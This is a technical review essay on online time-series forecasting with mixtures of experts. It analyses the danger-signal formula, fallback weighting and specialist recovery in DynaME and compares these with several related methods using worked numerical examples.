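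Zhan and colleagues object to softmax gates because such gates let the current pattern gradually overwrite idle experts. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, and each expert's update is proportional to its weight. Suppose a winter specialist keeps a weight of 0.02 all summer. If the gradients are of similar size, 1,000 summer updates can move its parameters about as far from what it learned in winter as 20 updates at full weight would.

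Their tests support this only in part. Averaged over seven forecasting models, choosing the nearest expert gave a lower MSE than softmax gating on five of eight datasets, including 0.355 against 0.417 on exchange rates. On the traffic data, softmax gating had the lower MSE, 0.557 against 0.606. Adding CEP did not change any of the seven models' errors on that dataset, presumably because the pool never grew beyond one expert. Zhan and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, since the traffic data contain frequent small fluctuations rather than distinct regimes. But the softmax gate's 8% lower MSE suggests that several experts were useful there.

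CEP's labels are too coarse to identify this recurring drift. A mean and a standard deviation can't distinguish a Friday from a Saturday if the level stays within the threshold, and they can't distinguish the factory's eight-hour shifts from its twelve-hour ones. So by CEP's criterion, the dataset that Hong and colleagues chose to demonstrate recurring drift contains none.

DynaME's specialists have no lasting parameters to overwrite, although updates to the shared backbone do change the features they work with. However, with hourly data they can learn only from the past four weeks, so last winter's pattern is unavailable to them. CEP could keep a winter model without storing any raw data, which matters where consumption records are private. By default, though, it removes a model that has been idle for 1.5 times as long as it was in use. It would therefore remove a model used for three months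 of winter after four and a half idle months, well before the next winter. Zhan and colleagues recommend a higher threshold for yearly patterns.

Freezing old experts is another way to protect them. In *Mixture of Online and Offline Experts for Non-Stationary Time Series*, Zhao, Cao and Wan (2025) divide the stream into fixed-length intervals. Their system, MOOE, keeps a frozen expert for each of a limited number of past intervals and trains one online expert on the current interval. They argue that changing data can mislead an expert trained on the whole stream, while one trained from scratch on each interval has too few samples to be reliable early on. The frozen experts are meant to cover that early stage if an old pattern has returned.

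MOOE weights its experts by their past losses, but it must start each interval with preset weights. With 25 experts, its formula gives 52% of the weight to the online expert and 17% to the newest frozen one. In two email-sorting tests where users' interests changed and later returned, MOOE classified 97.1% and 96.0% of messages correctly, compared with 95.6% and 95.4% for the best alternative. Both tests involve classification rather than forecasting, and the theory assumes linear predictors that receive each outcome straight after predicting it. It is unclear how well the design would work for forecasts that can't be scored for 24 hours.

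### Creating and training specialists

*Dynamic TMoE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an expert when a statistical test detects a difference between recent data and a reference period. It adds a trend expert if the current model's errors follow a straight line, a seasonal expert if they are concentrated at a few frequencies, and a fluctuation expert if they change rapidly. It then trains only the new expert and the gate's output layer, using data from around the change. It also removes experts whose average weight stays low for several monitoring periods in a row.

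Leaving out this drift-triggered adaptation raised the MSE by only about 2% on each of two datasets, so most of the accuracy comes from the basic mixture. Individual design choices mattered more on a small dataset of illness cases, where retraining the existing experts instead of only the new one raised the MSE from 1.981 to 2.238, and never removing experts raised it to 2.260. The same two changes made almost no difference on exchange rates. The pool changes only during training, so after deployment it is as fixed as the pools of most other mixtures.

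*Fast Training of Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Forecasting via Expert Loss Integration* (El Mahtout and Ziel, 2026) addresses the weak training signal that experts receive when the gate gives them little weight. The loss is 25% the error of the combined forecast and 75% the average of the experts' own errors, so each expert learns from its own errors regardless of its weight. In the largest design, a linear expert and one small neural network learn from all the data, a second network learns from the latest two-thirds, and a third network learns from the latest one-third.

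On data for the daily flow of a Canadian river, training on the combined error alone raised the mean absolute error from 6.99 to 8.12. The test set had only 30 observations, and the comparison covered only two values of the weighting. Removing the experts' own errors also removes their separate training windows, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

This approach differs from CEP's, which prevents idle experts from learning, because the two serve different purposes. An expert meant to preserve last winter's pattern should not learn from summer data, while one meant to be useful now should learn from every new observation. El Mahtout and Ziel describe their loss as a way to encourage specialisation, but as printed it leaves out the gate's weights and scores each expert on its accuracy over its whole training window, so any specialisation has to come from differences in those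 windows or in the experts' structure. DynaME achieves both effects without a special loss because each specialist has its own regression and its own samples.

### Why specialists fail when the pattern is new

At the start of an emergent drift, all of DynaME's samples come from before the change. With hourly data and a horizon of 24, the first training pair with an entirely new outcome becomes available after 24 hours, and the first pair with a new lookback window as well becomes available after 120 hours. A daily specialist with eight samples needs 12 days to replace all its old data, and a weekly specialist with three samples needs 25 days. Until then, each specialist is fitted to a mixture of old and new data, as in the second week of the tariff example.

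Such mixtures can be worse than no memory. In classification tests, Wu and colleagues compared a system that stores past data with one that discards its data at each detected change. Storing data raised accuracy by 3.09 percentage points when each stored batch held a single pattern, but lowered it by 3.67 points when the batches straddled the changes.

A new regime can also disrupt the search for periods. Suppose the level jumps by three times the standard deviation of the daily cycle. Two weeks later, the jump sits in the middle of a 672-hour buffer, and the strongest wave completes just one cycle over the whole buffer. Its amplitude is 1.9 standard deviations, against 1.4 for the daily cycle. Unless the software screens out periods as long as the buffer, a specialist can be assigned to this one and have no earlier sample to learn from.

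The other designs have the same gap. CEP creates a new model only if the mean has moved far enough, and that model begins as a copy of an old one. Dynamic TMoE can't add experts after deployment. MOOE's frozen experts are fitted only to past intervals, and its online expert has been trained on little or no data from the new pattern. Even El Mahtout and Ziel's network with the shortest training window begins with only old data.

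Wu and colleagues prove a related result for their own system. Under certain conditions, the benefit of a stored expert depends on how much more accurate it is than a model relearning the pattern from new data. When a pattern first appears, this benefit is zero, apart from a small term for the first batch. An old specialist can still help by luck, as the Saturday model did in the French lockdown, but adding more specialists does not replace learning. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) reports that static experts tended to fail together under a lockdown, even when they were diverse. Their typical error stayed near 2,400 megawatts with seven families of models in the pool, while pools that also included continually updated models had an error of about 1,100 megawatts.

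## A danger signal computed from recent forecast errors

DynaME tracks the error of its own combined forecast as an indirect test of whether its specialists still fit the stream. It turns any abrupt change in that error into a number between 0 and 1, which Hong and colleagues call the danger signal. A higher signal shifts more weight to the generalist.

### The two formulas

At each step t, DynaME computes the latest MSE, updates a running average A of it, and compares the two:

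Aₜ = 0.05 MSEₜ + 0.95 Aₜ₋₁

dₜ = 1 − exp(−0.01 (MSEₜ − Aₜ)²).

The running average is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives older scores less weight. A score from 14 steps ago has about half the weight of the newest one.

Hong and colleagues use a smoothing factor of 0.95, which weights the old average in their formula. By the usual convention, described in Montana State University's course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, the smoothing factor weights the newest value, so DynaME's would be 0.05. Anyone who passes 0.95 to software that follows the usual convention gets an average almost equal to the latest score, and the danger signal nearly disappears.

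Suppose the average is 2 and the MSE jumps to 22. The new average is 0.05 × 22 + 0.95 × 2 = 3, the deviation is 19, and d = 1 − exp(−3.61), or about 0.97. If the two weights were swapped, the average would be 21, the deviation 1, and d only 0.01.

The new score enters the average before the comparison, so the deviation is always 95% of the gap between the new score and the old average. A deviation of 1 gives a signal of 0.01, 5 gives 0.22, and 10 gives 0.63. Hong and colleagues chose this shape so that the signal stays near 0 for fluctuations between 0 and 1 and responds strongly to deviations over 10.

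The starting value for the average is unspecified. The Montana State notes recommend using the mean of preliminary data, which seems sensible here too. Starting at zero on a dataset with a typical MSE of 4 would produce a small false alarm of about 0.13.

### The alarm fades as the average catches up

Suppose the MSE stays at 22 after the jump. The average moves 5% of the way toward 22 at every step, so the deviation shrinks even though the forecasts haven't improved. After 13 more steps, the average is about 12 and d is 0.61. After 45, the average is about 20 and d is 0.04. A steady error of 22 then gives the same signal as a steady error of 2, because d measures recent change in the error, not its size.

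With hourly data, the alarm's 45 steps last less than two days, but the specialists don't get their first entirely new training pair until 120 hours have passed. Hong and colleagues use the same smoothing factor for every dataset, so the alarm fades sooner when readings are more frequent, after about 11 hours on ETTm1 and seven and a half on the weather data.

This is only partly a defect. If demand becomes permanently noisier, no forecaster can bring the error back to its old level, so an alarm that required this would never end. The gate also keeps learning during the alarm, so it may have shifted weight to the generalist on its own before the signal fades.

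The example assumes that the MSE stays at 22 even after weight has moved to the generalist. If the generalist copes better than the specialists, something odd can happen. MSEₜ is the error of the combined forecast, and DynaME recomputes that forecast with weights that depend on the previous step's danger signal. Suppose the score is 22 when the specialists have most of the weight and 5 when the generalist does:

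- At the first step, the score is 22 and d is 0.97, so weight moves to the generalist.
- At the second step, the score is 5. The average is still about 3, so the deviation is only 1.9 and d falls to 0.04. Weight returns to the specialists.
- At the third step, the score is 22 again and d is 0.96.

The alarm would switch on and off at alternate steps, and the forecasts would alternate with it. A smaller rise could settle at a value in between, and training keeps changing all the numbers, so it is hard to predict how often this happens on real data. Hong and colleagues do not discuss this alternation, but it follows from the order of operations in their algorithm.

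### A fall in error also raises the alarm

Because the formula squares the deviation, a sharp improvement has the same effect as a sharp deterioration. In the long example, the MSE has stayed at 22 for 45 steps and the average has reached about 20. If the specialists recover and the MSE drops to 2, d jumps from 0.04 to 0.95 and stays above 0.5 for 15 steps, which moves weight away from the specialists even though they have become reliable again.

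Hong and colleagues describe the signal as a response to error spikes, so the alarm as errors fall is probably unintended. A needless fallback does little harm if the generalist's forecasts are nearly as good as the specialists' in calm periods.

### The same rise counts differently on different datasets

The signal d reaches 0.5 at a deviation of about 8.3, which requires the MSE to rise about 8.8 above the old average in a single step. This threshold is the same for every dataset, but typical errors differ between datasets. The table lists the MSE that would bring d to 0.5 on each dataset if the running average equaled DynaME's average MSE there, with PatchTST and a horizon of 24.

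| Dataset | Average MSE | Score needed for d = 0.5 | Multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.376 | 9.1 | 24 |
| ETTm1 | 0.439 | 9.2 | 21 |
| Weather | 0.845 | 9.6 | 11 |
| ETTh2 | 1.676 | 10.4 | 6 |
| Electricity | 4.073 | 12.8 | 3 |

If drift tripled the error on the traffic data from 0.4 to 1.2, the deviation would be 0.76 and the signal d would be 0.006, so the mechanism would effectively be off. On the electricity data, a tripling in one step would bring d to nearly 0.5. Hong and colleagues tested removing the signal on ETTh2 and electricity, the two datasets with the highest errors. They chose these because both contain sharp spikes. Nobody has shown that the signal helps on the other three datasets.

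The coefficient of 0.01 also depends on the units. If the town's operator computed errors in megawatts, with a standard deviation of 80, every squared error would be 6,400 times larger and ordinary fluctuations would keep d near 1.

DynaME computes one signal for the whole dataset from an error averaged over all the series. So if only one of the 321 electricity clients changed, that client's own MSE would have to rise by about 2,800 to bring d to 0.5. Its forecasts would have to miss by about 53 standard deviations every hour.

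The formula also does not account for how much the scores normally vary. If they were independent and normally distributed around a fixed mean, with a standard deviation of 5, d would average about 0.17 without drift. Real scores overlap and have occasional large peaks, so the average would differ, but a volatile dataset will always produce some danger signal even without drift.

### A lasting change enters the score one value at a time

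The feedback delay makes the alarm weaker as well as later. Suppose a regime change will eventually raise the MSE from 2 to 22. Only one changed outcome enters the score at each step, so the MSE rises by 20/H per step if all the changed outcomes are equally hard to forecast. The average also rises, more slowly, which reduces the deviation. With a horizon of 24, d doesn't pass 0.5 until the 15th hour and peaks at 0.72 in the 24th, compared with 0.97 for a sudden jump of the same size.

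Longer horizons make this much worse. The deviation can never exceed 19/H times the total rise, which gives the following peaks if moving weight to the generalist does not itself change the error:

| Horizon | Peak d when the MSE rises from 2 to 22 | Total rise needed for d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 8.8 |
| 24 | 0.72 | 14.9 |
| 48 | 0.41 | 23.0 |
| 96 | 0.14 | 42.4 |

At a horizon of 96, the signal barely responds to an eleven-fold increase in error. Errors tend to be larger at long horizons, which helps a little, but Hong and colleagues report the effect of removing the signal only at a horizon of 24. The signal barely responds to incremental drift at any horizon. If the MSE rises by 20 over 500 steps, d never exceeds 0.006.

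### Outliers and lasting changes

A single bad reading makes the score jump suddenly, which a regime change does not do. Suppose the town's demand is 500 megawatts, as forecast, but a faulty meter reports 2,250. The forecast appears to miss by about 22 standard deviations, which adds roughly 20 to the MSE of a 24-hour forecast. The score jumps from 2 to 22, as in the first worked example, and d is 0.97.

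If demand had permanently moved to 2,250 megawatts, the first changed hour would have given the same MSE and the same d. No rule that uses only this score can distinguish the two cases.

One step later, the MSE is still 22 after the fault but has risen to 42 after the lasting change. The danger signal hardly reflects this difference because it is already close to its maximum, at 0.96 after the fault and almost exactly 1 after the lasting change.

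The fault also triggers a second alarm. The bad hour stays in the scored window for 24 steps, and over that time d fades to 0.29 while the average rises to 16. When the hour drops out of the window, the MSE returns to 2 and d leaps to 0.84. So one wrong reading causes two alarms a day apart, the second at a moment when nothing is wrong. (This assumes that the bad value does not spoil later forecasts by sitting in their lookback windows. If it does, the errors stay high for longer.)

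This problem also arises in changepoint detection, the task of finding when the process behind a series changed. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, note that many traditional methods infer extra changes to fit outliers. They show that a loss is robust to arbitrarily extreme values only if it is bounded, meaning that it stops growing beyond some size of error. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) applies this idea to streaming data by capping the squared error at a maximum chosen by the user.

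The danger signal also cannot exceed 1, but this limit applies only after the outlier has dominated the 24-hour average. Capping each hour's squared error before averaging would work better. With a cap of 9, the faulty reading would add only 9/24, or 0.375, to the MSE, while a lasting miss of three standard deviations would still add 9 after a full day. The coefficient of 0.01 would also have to rise, because otherwise d could not go much above 0.5 with capped errors. No one has tried this in DynaME.

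### Whether the settings matter

Hong and colleagues write that the safety mechanism only has to detect spikes and is "insensitive to parameter variations". They fixed the smoothing factor at 0.95 and the coefficient at 0.01 in all their experiments. Their published sensitivity tests vary only the number of specialists and samples per specialist, so no results support the claim.

The signal itself is sensitive to both the coefficient and the smoothing factor. Raising the coefficient to 0.1 lowers the deviation needed for d = 0.5 from 8.3 to 2.6, and cutting the coefficient to 0.001 raises the deviation to 26. With a smoothing factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95, the alarm in the first example takes about 230 steps, rather than 45, to fade to 0.04. At a horizon of 96, the same change raises the peak in the regime-change example from 0.14 to 0.80.

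The statement may still be true of the forecasts. If the errors on a dataset are either small or very large, d is close to 0 or 1 under any reasonable setting, and the exact numbers hardly matter. This is plausible for a series with spikes far above 10, but much less so for moderate changes in error, which fall on the steep part of the curve, and for long horizons, where the smoothing factor can determine whether there is an alarm at all.

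Another reason for caution is that a similar alarm was sensitive to its threshold setting. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) describes a forecaster of cloud computing workloads that updates itself only when its recent errors exceed a threshold. In a test of 301 steps, the workload was multiplied by 1.5 halfway through. With the threshold at the model's normal error, the system updated 36 times and had a mean absolute error of 0.1679. At 1.1 times the normal error, it updated 24 times and the error was 0.1708. At 1.3 times, it updated only three times and the error was 0.1779, no better than that of a frozen model. DynaME may well be less sensitive to its settings because it uses a smooth curve instead of a hard threshold, but this needs a test.

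### Possible repairs

The simplest change would be to ignore falls in error and divide the deviation by the average:

dₜ = 1 − exp(−c rₜ²), where rₜ = max(0, (MSEₜ − Aₜ) / Aₜ).

With c = 0.25, the signal is about 0.53 when the error triples in one step, whether the MSE goes from 0.4 to 1.2 or from 4 to 12. The drawback is that a harmless rise from 0.01 to 0.03 gives the same signal. The signal would also fade and lag much as before. This formula is a suggestion based on the arithmetic above, and Hong and colleagues did not test anything like it.

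*Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system, D³A, which compares the mean of the latest losses with the mean of all losses since the last reset and divides the difference by a measure of their spread. It raises an alarm only when the recent mean is higher, because a lower loss means the model is doing well. It also resets its records at regular intervals so that a long run of high losses doesn't inflate the baseline. The whole method cut the MSE of a simple convolutional network by 43.9% on average, or by 32% in a more realistic test with delayed feedback. But D³A also retrains the model in a new way after each alarm, so we can't tell from these figures how much the one-sided rule contributed.

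D³A's scaling is also flawed because it divides the spread by the square root of the number of all stored losses, not just those in the recent window. The same rise in error therefore looks more significant the longer the system has run since its last reset.

The evidence on relative deviations is thin. In *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Kwak, Jung and Park (2026) trained a small network to predict rises in error and used it to decide when to retrain a forecaster. They defined the rise in absolute terms in one version and relative to recent error in another. The relative version brought no gain. Over eight datasets, the average MSE was 0.2857 for both versions with one forecasting model, 0.2708 (absolute) and 0.2714 (relative) with a second, and 0.3157 and 0.3189 with a third. However, their system standardises its inputs and output,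 which already removes most differences in scale, and DynaME has no such step.

Two other results from Kwak and colleagues are more relevant to DynaME's design. Removing the recent averages from the network's input raised the MSE by 2.6% on average, which supports DynaME's choice to compare each score with a running baseline. Giving the network only the latest state instead of the last 24 raised it by 3.4%, with an increase on every dataset. A signal based on several successive scores could probably also better distinguish an outlier from a lasting change.

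The system could keep the alarm from fading by comparing its errors with a fixed reference. Miao and colleagues use the model's mean error on validation data, so a lasting rise in error keeps triggering updates. The reference has to be accurate. In the test with the sudden change, replacing the measured value of 0.1639 with a rounded 0.17 cut the number of updates from 42 to 23 and raised the error from 0.1674 to 0.1722.

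Comparing errors with a fixed reference can also miss room for improvement, because an error that matches its past level may still be much larger than necessary. On a second set of workloads, with no artificial change, the alarm never went off in 301 steps and the error stayed at 0.0312. Miao and colleagues take the lack of alarms as a sign that the detector is suitably conservative, but updating at every step would have cut the error by more than half, to 0.0139.

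None of these changes removes the lag. Scoring the first hour of each forecast separately would shorten it, since that hour's outcome arrives after one step instead of 24. A regime change would then raise the score at once rather than gradually, but so would every faulty reading, and a model can forecast the next hour well and the rest of the day poorly. Li and colleagues use the inputs instead. Their system compares the current lookback window with the latest complete pair of input and outcome and adjusts the model before the new outcomes arrive. It had a lower MSE than PROCEED in 44 of 45 test settings, though a method that relies on new inputs alone can miss real drift.

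## Shifting weight from the specialists to the generalist

DynaME uses the danger signal d to decide how far to override the gate. The gate proposes a set of weights ω̃, and DynaME mixes them with a second set that gives everything to the generalist:

ω = (1 − γ) ω̃ + γ [1, 0, …, 0], where γ = b + d(1 − b).

The constant b is the minimum reliance on the generalist. Hong and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. When d is 0, γ equals b and the gate's weights change little, and when d is 1, the generalist gets all the weight.

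Suppose the gate gives the generalist 0.2 and three specialists 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and b is 0.1. In calm conditions, the generalist's final weight is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, and the specialists get 0.36, 0.27 and 0.09. If the MSE then jumps from 2 to 22 in one step, d is 0.97 and γ is 0.973. The generalist's weight rises to about 0.98, and the three specialists share the remaining 0.02.

How much this helps depends on the horizon, because the danger signal is weaker when a regime change enters the score gradually. The table uses the peak signals calculated earlier for a change that raises the MSE from 2 to 22. The last column assumes that every specialist's forecast is five standard deviations too high and the generalist's is one standard deviation too high.

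| Horizon | Peak d | Generalist's weight | Squared error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 | 0.28 | 15.1 |
| 96 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 12.1 |
| 48 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 7.3 |
| 24 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.2 |

At a horizon of 96, the fallback removes only a fifth of the error, even though a much better forecast is available. A full fallback can be no more accurate than the generalist. If the generalist also misses by five standard deviations, moving weight to it does not reduce the error.

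The fallback can even make the forecast worse when the experts' errors have opposite signs, because shifting the weights can stop the errors from cancelling. If the generalist is 2 too high and the specialists are 1 too low, the squared error is 0.03 with the calm weights and 3.7 with the alarm weights. Such cancellation was valuable during the French lockdown, when including the inaccurate Saturday model improved the combined forecast.

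The minimum weight b adds little error by comparison, and it ensures that the generalist always has enough weight to keep learning. If the specialists are exactly right, the generalist is off by 1, and the gate would otherwise give it no weight, then setting b to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the squared error. Setting b to 0.3 adds 0.09.

### The fallback treats all specialists alike

Since 1 − γ equals (1 − b)(1 − d), the alarm multiplies every specialist's weight by the same factor. In the example, the specialists' weights stay in the ratio 4 : 3 : 1 throughout. The rule cannot keep a specialist that still works and drop the others.

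Any jump in error raises d, whether the drift is emergent or recurring. If the gate relies too heavily on the daily specialist at the start of a weekend, the errors can jump. The weekly specialist may have the right forecast, but the rise in d reduces its weight along with the other specialists' weights. The generalist then takes over, even though the specialists are meant to handle recurring patterns like this one.

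MOOE, the system by Zhao and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and relies on its frozen experts to cover the start of a new interval. This works if the new interval repeats an old one. DynaME's rule works for intervals that don't, so a system that could tell the two cases apart early would need both methods.

### What the experts learn during an alarm

The weights also affect training. The derivative of the squared error with respect to expert i's forecast is 2(ŷ − y)ωᵢ, so an expert with more weight receives a stronger correction. When the generalist's weight goes from 0.28 to 0.98, the correction for a given combined error becomes 3.5 times as large. Hong and colleagues intend this effect to make the generalist adapt quickly while its forecasts keep the system stable.

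However, the combined error also changes with the weights. If the specialists miss by 5 and the generalist by 1, the combined error with calm weights is 3.88, and the generalist's correction is proportional to 3.88 × 0.28 = 1.09. With alarm weights, the combined error falls to 1.09, and the correction is proportional to 1.09 × 0.98 = 1.06, so the generalist doesn't learn any faster. It gets the full speed-up only if all the experts miss by the same amount.

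The alarm changes the value the generalist learns to forecast. With calm weights, the combined forecast would be perfect if the generalist's forecast were 12.9 standard deviations too low, because that would cancel the specialists' errors. Training therefore pushes the generalist past the truth. With alarm weights, the generalist's ideal forecast is only 0.1 standard deviations below the truth, so it can learn the new pattern rather than learn to compensate for failing specialists. This is arguably a better reason for the fallback than speed.

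The gate, meanwhile, learns very little because the correction to its scores contains the factor 1 − γ, which falls 33-fold, from 0.9 to 0.027. If the MSE stays at 22 and the alarm fades over 45 steps, the factor recovers gradually. For errors and forecasts of equal size, the gate's corrections over the first ten steps add up to about as much as the correction from one calm step, and those over all 45 steps to about as much as from 27 calm steps.

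A gate that updates slowly is useful after a faulty meter reading, because one bad hour should not change how it weights the specialists. After a lasting change, slow updating delays the learning that could keep weight on the generalist once the alarm is over. The protection against outliers is also incomplete. DynaME weights each update by the previous step's danger signal, so the first update after a jump still uses weights from the calm period and passes the large error to the gate at full strength.

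The alarm also affects the specialists through the shared backbone, which then learns almost entirely from the generalist's errors. At the next step, DynaME recomputes the features of the old windows and refits every specialist to them. The specialists therefore never use outdated features, but the new features can change the measured similarity between the current window and each old one, which changes the specialists' forecasts. This could improve the forecasts if the new features separate the old regime from the new, or worsen them if the features lose details of the weekly pattern. Hong and colleagues did not test this separately.

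Zhu and colleagues avoid the issue in Dynamic TMoE by freezing the existing experts while a new one learns. This preserves the old knowledge but requires a separate training phase, whereas DynaME has to forecast at every step.

The fallback also conflicts with the common practice of spreading weight across experts. Sun and colleagues list smooth learning across all experts as a benefit of a dense gate, and many sparse mixtures add a penalty to stop the gate from favouring a few experts. One version is the number of experts times the sum of their squared average weights. With four experts, it is 1 for equal weights, 1.2 for the calm weights in the example and 3.8 for the alarm weights. Applying such a penalty to DynaME's final weights would train the system to counteract the fallback, so it should be applied to the gate's own weights instead.

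### Results with and without the signal

Hong and colleagues turned off the danger signal on ETTh2 and the electricity benchmark, at a horizon of 24, with three backbones. These were PatchTST, iTransformer (a Transformer that treats each whole series as one unit) and xPatch (which combines a simple feed-forward network with a convolutional one). The table gives the MSE.

| Backbone | Dataset | Without the signal | With the signal | Reduction |
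|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | ETTh2 | 1.906 | 1.676 | 12% |
| PatchTST | Electricity | 4.905 | 4.073 | 17% |
| iTransformer | ETTh2 | 2.318 | 1.854 | 20% |
| iTransformer | Electricity | 4.719 | 3.834 | 19% |
| xPatch | ETTh2 | 2.281 | 1.845 | 19% |
| xPatch | Electricity | 5.136 | 4.177 | 19% |

The danger signal reduces error by a large and consistent amount, but much of that reduction only makes up for how poorly DynaME does without it. Without the signal, DynaME does worse in five of the six cases than plain online fine-tuning, a method in the paper's main comparison that updates the whole backbone by gradient descent and has no specialists. With iTransformer, its error is 2.318 against fine-tuning's 1.934 on ETTh2, and 4.719 against 3.899 on electricity. With PatchTST, its error on electricity is 4.905 against 4.225. With xPatch, its error on both datasets is higher than that of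 every method in the main comparison, including fine-tuning. The exception is PatchTST on ETTh2, where its error is 1.906 against 2.062.

So on these two datasets, the specialists usually make forecasts worse unless something limits their influence. For PatchTST on electricity, going from fine-tuning to the mixture without the signal raises the MSE by 0.680. Switching on the signal then lowers it by 0.832, for a net reduction of 0.152, or 3.6%. With iTransformer, the net reduction is 1.7% on electricity and 4.1% on ETTh2. Hong and colleagues don't make this comparison, but all the figures are in their tables. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuned model and the mixture also differ in how they are trained.

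It also casts doubt on whether the gate can manage the specialists by itself, because a gate that reliably gave little weight to irrelevant experts would never leave the mixture much worse than its generalist. Hong and colleagues argue that the gate learns to do this, which may be true for an unnecessary specialist when the series is stable.

Both datasets contain sharp error spikes, so the benefit is probably smaller on datasets without them. Hong and colleagues treat the spikes as a clear sign of emergent drift but do not identify the events that caused them. Some could come from outliers or from familiar patterns that the system handled badly.

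The comparison also doesn't show why the danger signal helps. The signal raises the generalist's average weight, and a higher constant weight might bring part of the same benefit without a detector. Hong and colleagues tried values of the minimum weight, b, only up to 0.3. If they tuned b with the signal on and kept that value when they switched it off, the version without the signal was at a disadvantage, because it would probably need a higher minimum. A fair test would compare the signal with the best constant weight from a range extending well above 0.3.

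A second missing test would use the signal when forecasting but not when training. The two versions of DynaME learn with different weights from the first alarm onward, so by a later spike they have different backbones, generalists and gates. Better forecasts during that spike could come from the fallback or from what the system learned during earlier alarms.

The paper plots the error at each step for one volatile stretch per dataset, steps 3,200 to 3,400 of ETTh2 and steps 1,600 to 1,800 of electricity. In both, the danger signal rises when the error spikes. The full model's error then comes down, while the error of the version without the signal stays high and unstable. The signal can't prevent the first spike because it rises only in response to it.

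These stretches are a small part of the online phase, which covers the last three-quarters of each dataset, or about 13,000 steps of ETTh2 and 19,700 of electricity. For one 200-step stretch to produce the whole gain with PatchTST, its average MSE would have to fall by 15 on ETTh2 and by 82 on electricity. At least on electricity, the gain probably comes from several episodes, and two plots can't show whether the others went equally well.

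The plots also show only the combined error, but the generalist's own error during a spike would settle the matter. If the generalist had a low error while the specialists' errors were high, the fallback would be working as designed. If all the experts had high errors at first, the improvement would have to come from faster or better-directed learning. DynaME already computes every expert's forecast for the newest complete pair at each step, so anyone rerunning the experiment could record these errors with almost no extra work.

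### When the specialists should regain their weight

Hong and colleagues describe the generalist as a buffer until the specialists have enough new data to recover, but the formula does not measure whether they do. Weight returns to the specialists when the danger signal falls, which happens when the running average of the error catches up.

Suppose that, at a horizon of 24, a regime change raises the MSE from 2 to 22 and the error stays there. The signal peaks after 24 hours and is back to 0.04 by about hour 58. With the earlier gate weights, the generalist's share has dropped to 0.31 by then, and the specialists again make up more than two-thirds of the forecast.

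At hour 58, a daily specialist with eight samples has two whose outcomes come entirely from the new regime and a third whose outcome is partly new. The other five come wholly from the old regime. The weekly specialist gets its first sample with any new outcome at hour 145 and needs 25 days to replace all three of its samples. Unless the gate has learned to avoid the weekly specialist, the system goes back to it while it still reflects the old regime.

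A longer memory in the running average would postpone this. In the example with a sudden jump to 22, the alarm would last 25 days if the smoothing factor were about 0.996 instead of 0.95. But the daily specialist needs a delay of only 12 days, so a single signal can't suit every specialist.

Returning to the specialists too late usually does less harm than returning too early. If the specialists still miss by 5 and the generalist by 1, a generalist weight of 0.31 gives a squared error of about 14, compared with 1.2 under the full alarm. Returning late gives up the specialists' advantage in normal conditions. Plain fine-tuning gives a rough idea of how a generalist performs alone. At a horizon of 24, with PatchTST and iTransformer, its MSE ranges from 1% lower than DynaME's to 36% higher across the five datasets. A few weeks at up to 36% more error would add less total error than a few days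 at twelve times the error.

One possible simple fix is to multiply each specialist's weight by the share of its samples that postdate the alarm, and give the remainder to the generalist. The daily specialist would then regain its full weight over 12 days and the weekly one over 25. But after a faulty reading or a two-day storm, the old samples are still representative, and the rule would give good specialists too little weight for weeks. It would need a second check that restores a specialist early if its recent forecasts have been accurate.

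That check should probably require several good forecasts in a row. Zhu and colleagues are similarly patient before they remove an expert. Their gate also carries a memory from one segment of data to the next, which is meant to prevent erratic switching. DynaME's gate has no such memory, so its weights can alternate with the danger signal.

Dynamic TMoE also stores the gate's internal state whenever it detects drift. If a later state resembles a stored one, the gate mixes the two, so it can return to an earlier choice of experts without relearning it. A similar store could help DynaME when a disruption ends and the previous regime returns. At present, the resulting drop in error would only set off another alarm.

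### Testing whether enough new data have arrived

*When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) describes CALIPER, which uses the data themselves to test whether enough observations have arrived since a drift to retrain a model safely. It needs a separate detector to identify the drift, but it does not inspect the forecasting model's internals or run trial training.

CALIPER relies on the idea that in many systems, similar situations lead to similar next values. A forecast based on the most similar past situations should then beat one based on all of them, provided there are enough similar ones. After an alarm, CALIPER repeats four steps with each new observation:

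- It pairs every observation since the alarm with the one that followed, and sets the newest pair aside as a test.
- It gives each remaining pair the weight exp(−θr), where r is its distance from the test case divided by the average distance. It does this for seven values of θ from 0 to 16. At 0 all pairs count equally, and at 16 only the closest ones matter.
- It computes the effective sample size at θ = 16, which is (Σw)² / Σw², where w stands for the weights. For data with v variables, this must be at least 3(v + 1).
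- For each θ, it fits a weighted linear regression, forecasts the test value and adds the error to a running total. If the total never rises as θ increases, the data pass and the system retrains.

For a single hourly series whose distances are spread evenly between zero and twice their average, the effective sample size is about one-sixteenth of the number of pairs. The threshold for one variable is 6, so CALIPER needs about 96 pairs, or four days of data, before it can pass. DynaME takes a similar time, 120 hours, to get its first entirely new training pair.

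The required effective sample size grows quickly with the number of variables. For the 321 clients in the electricity benchmark, it is 966. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of pairs, so CALIPER would need at least 40 days of hourly data if it treated all the clients together. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that distances become unreliable in very high dimensions, and recommend using a more compact representation then.

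The CALIPER experiments used data from human motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and chaotic mathematical systems, with four types of model and two drift detectors. They compared CALIPER with retraining on a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 observations after each alarm, and with incremental updating, which adjusts the existing model continuously.

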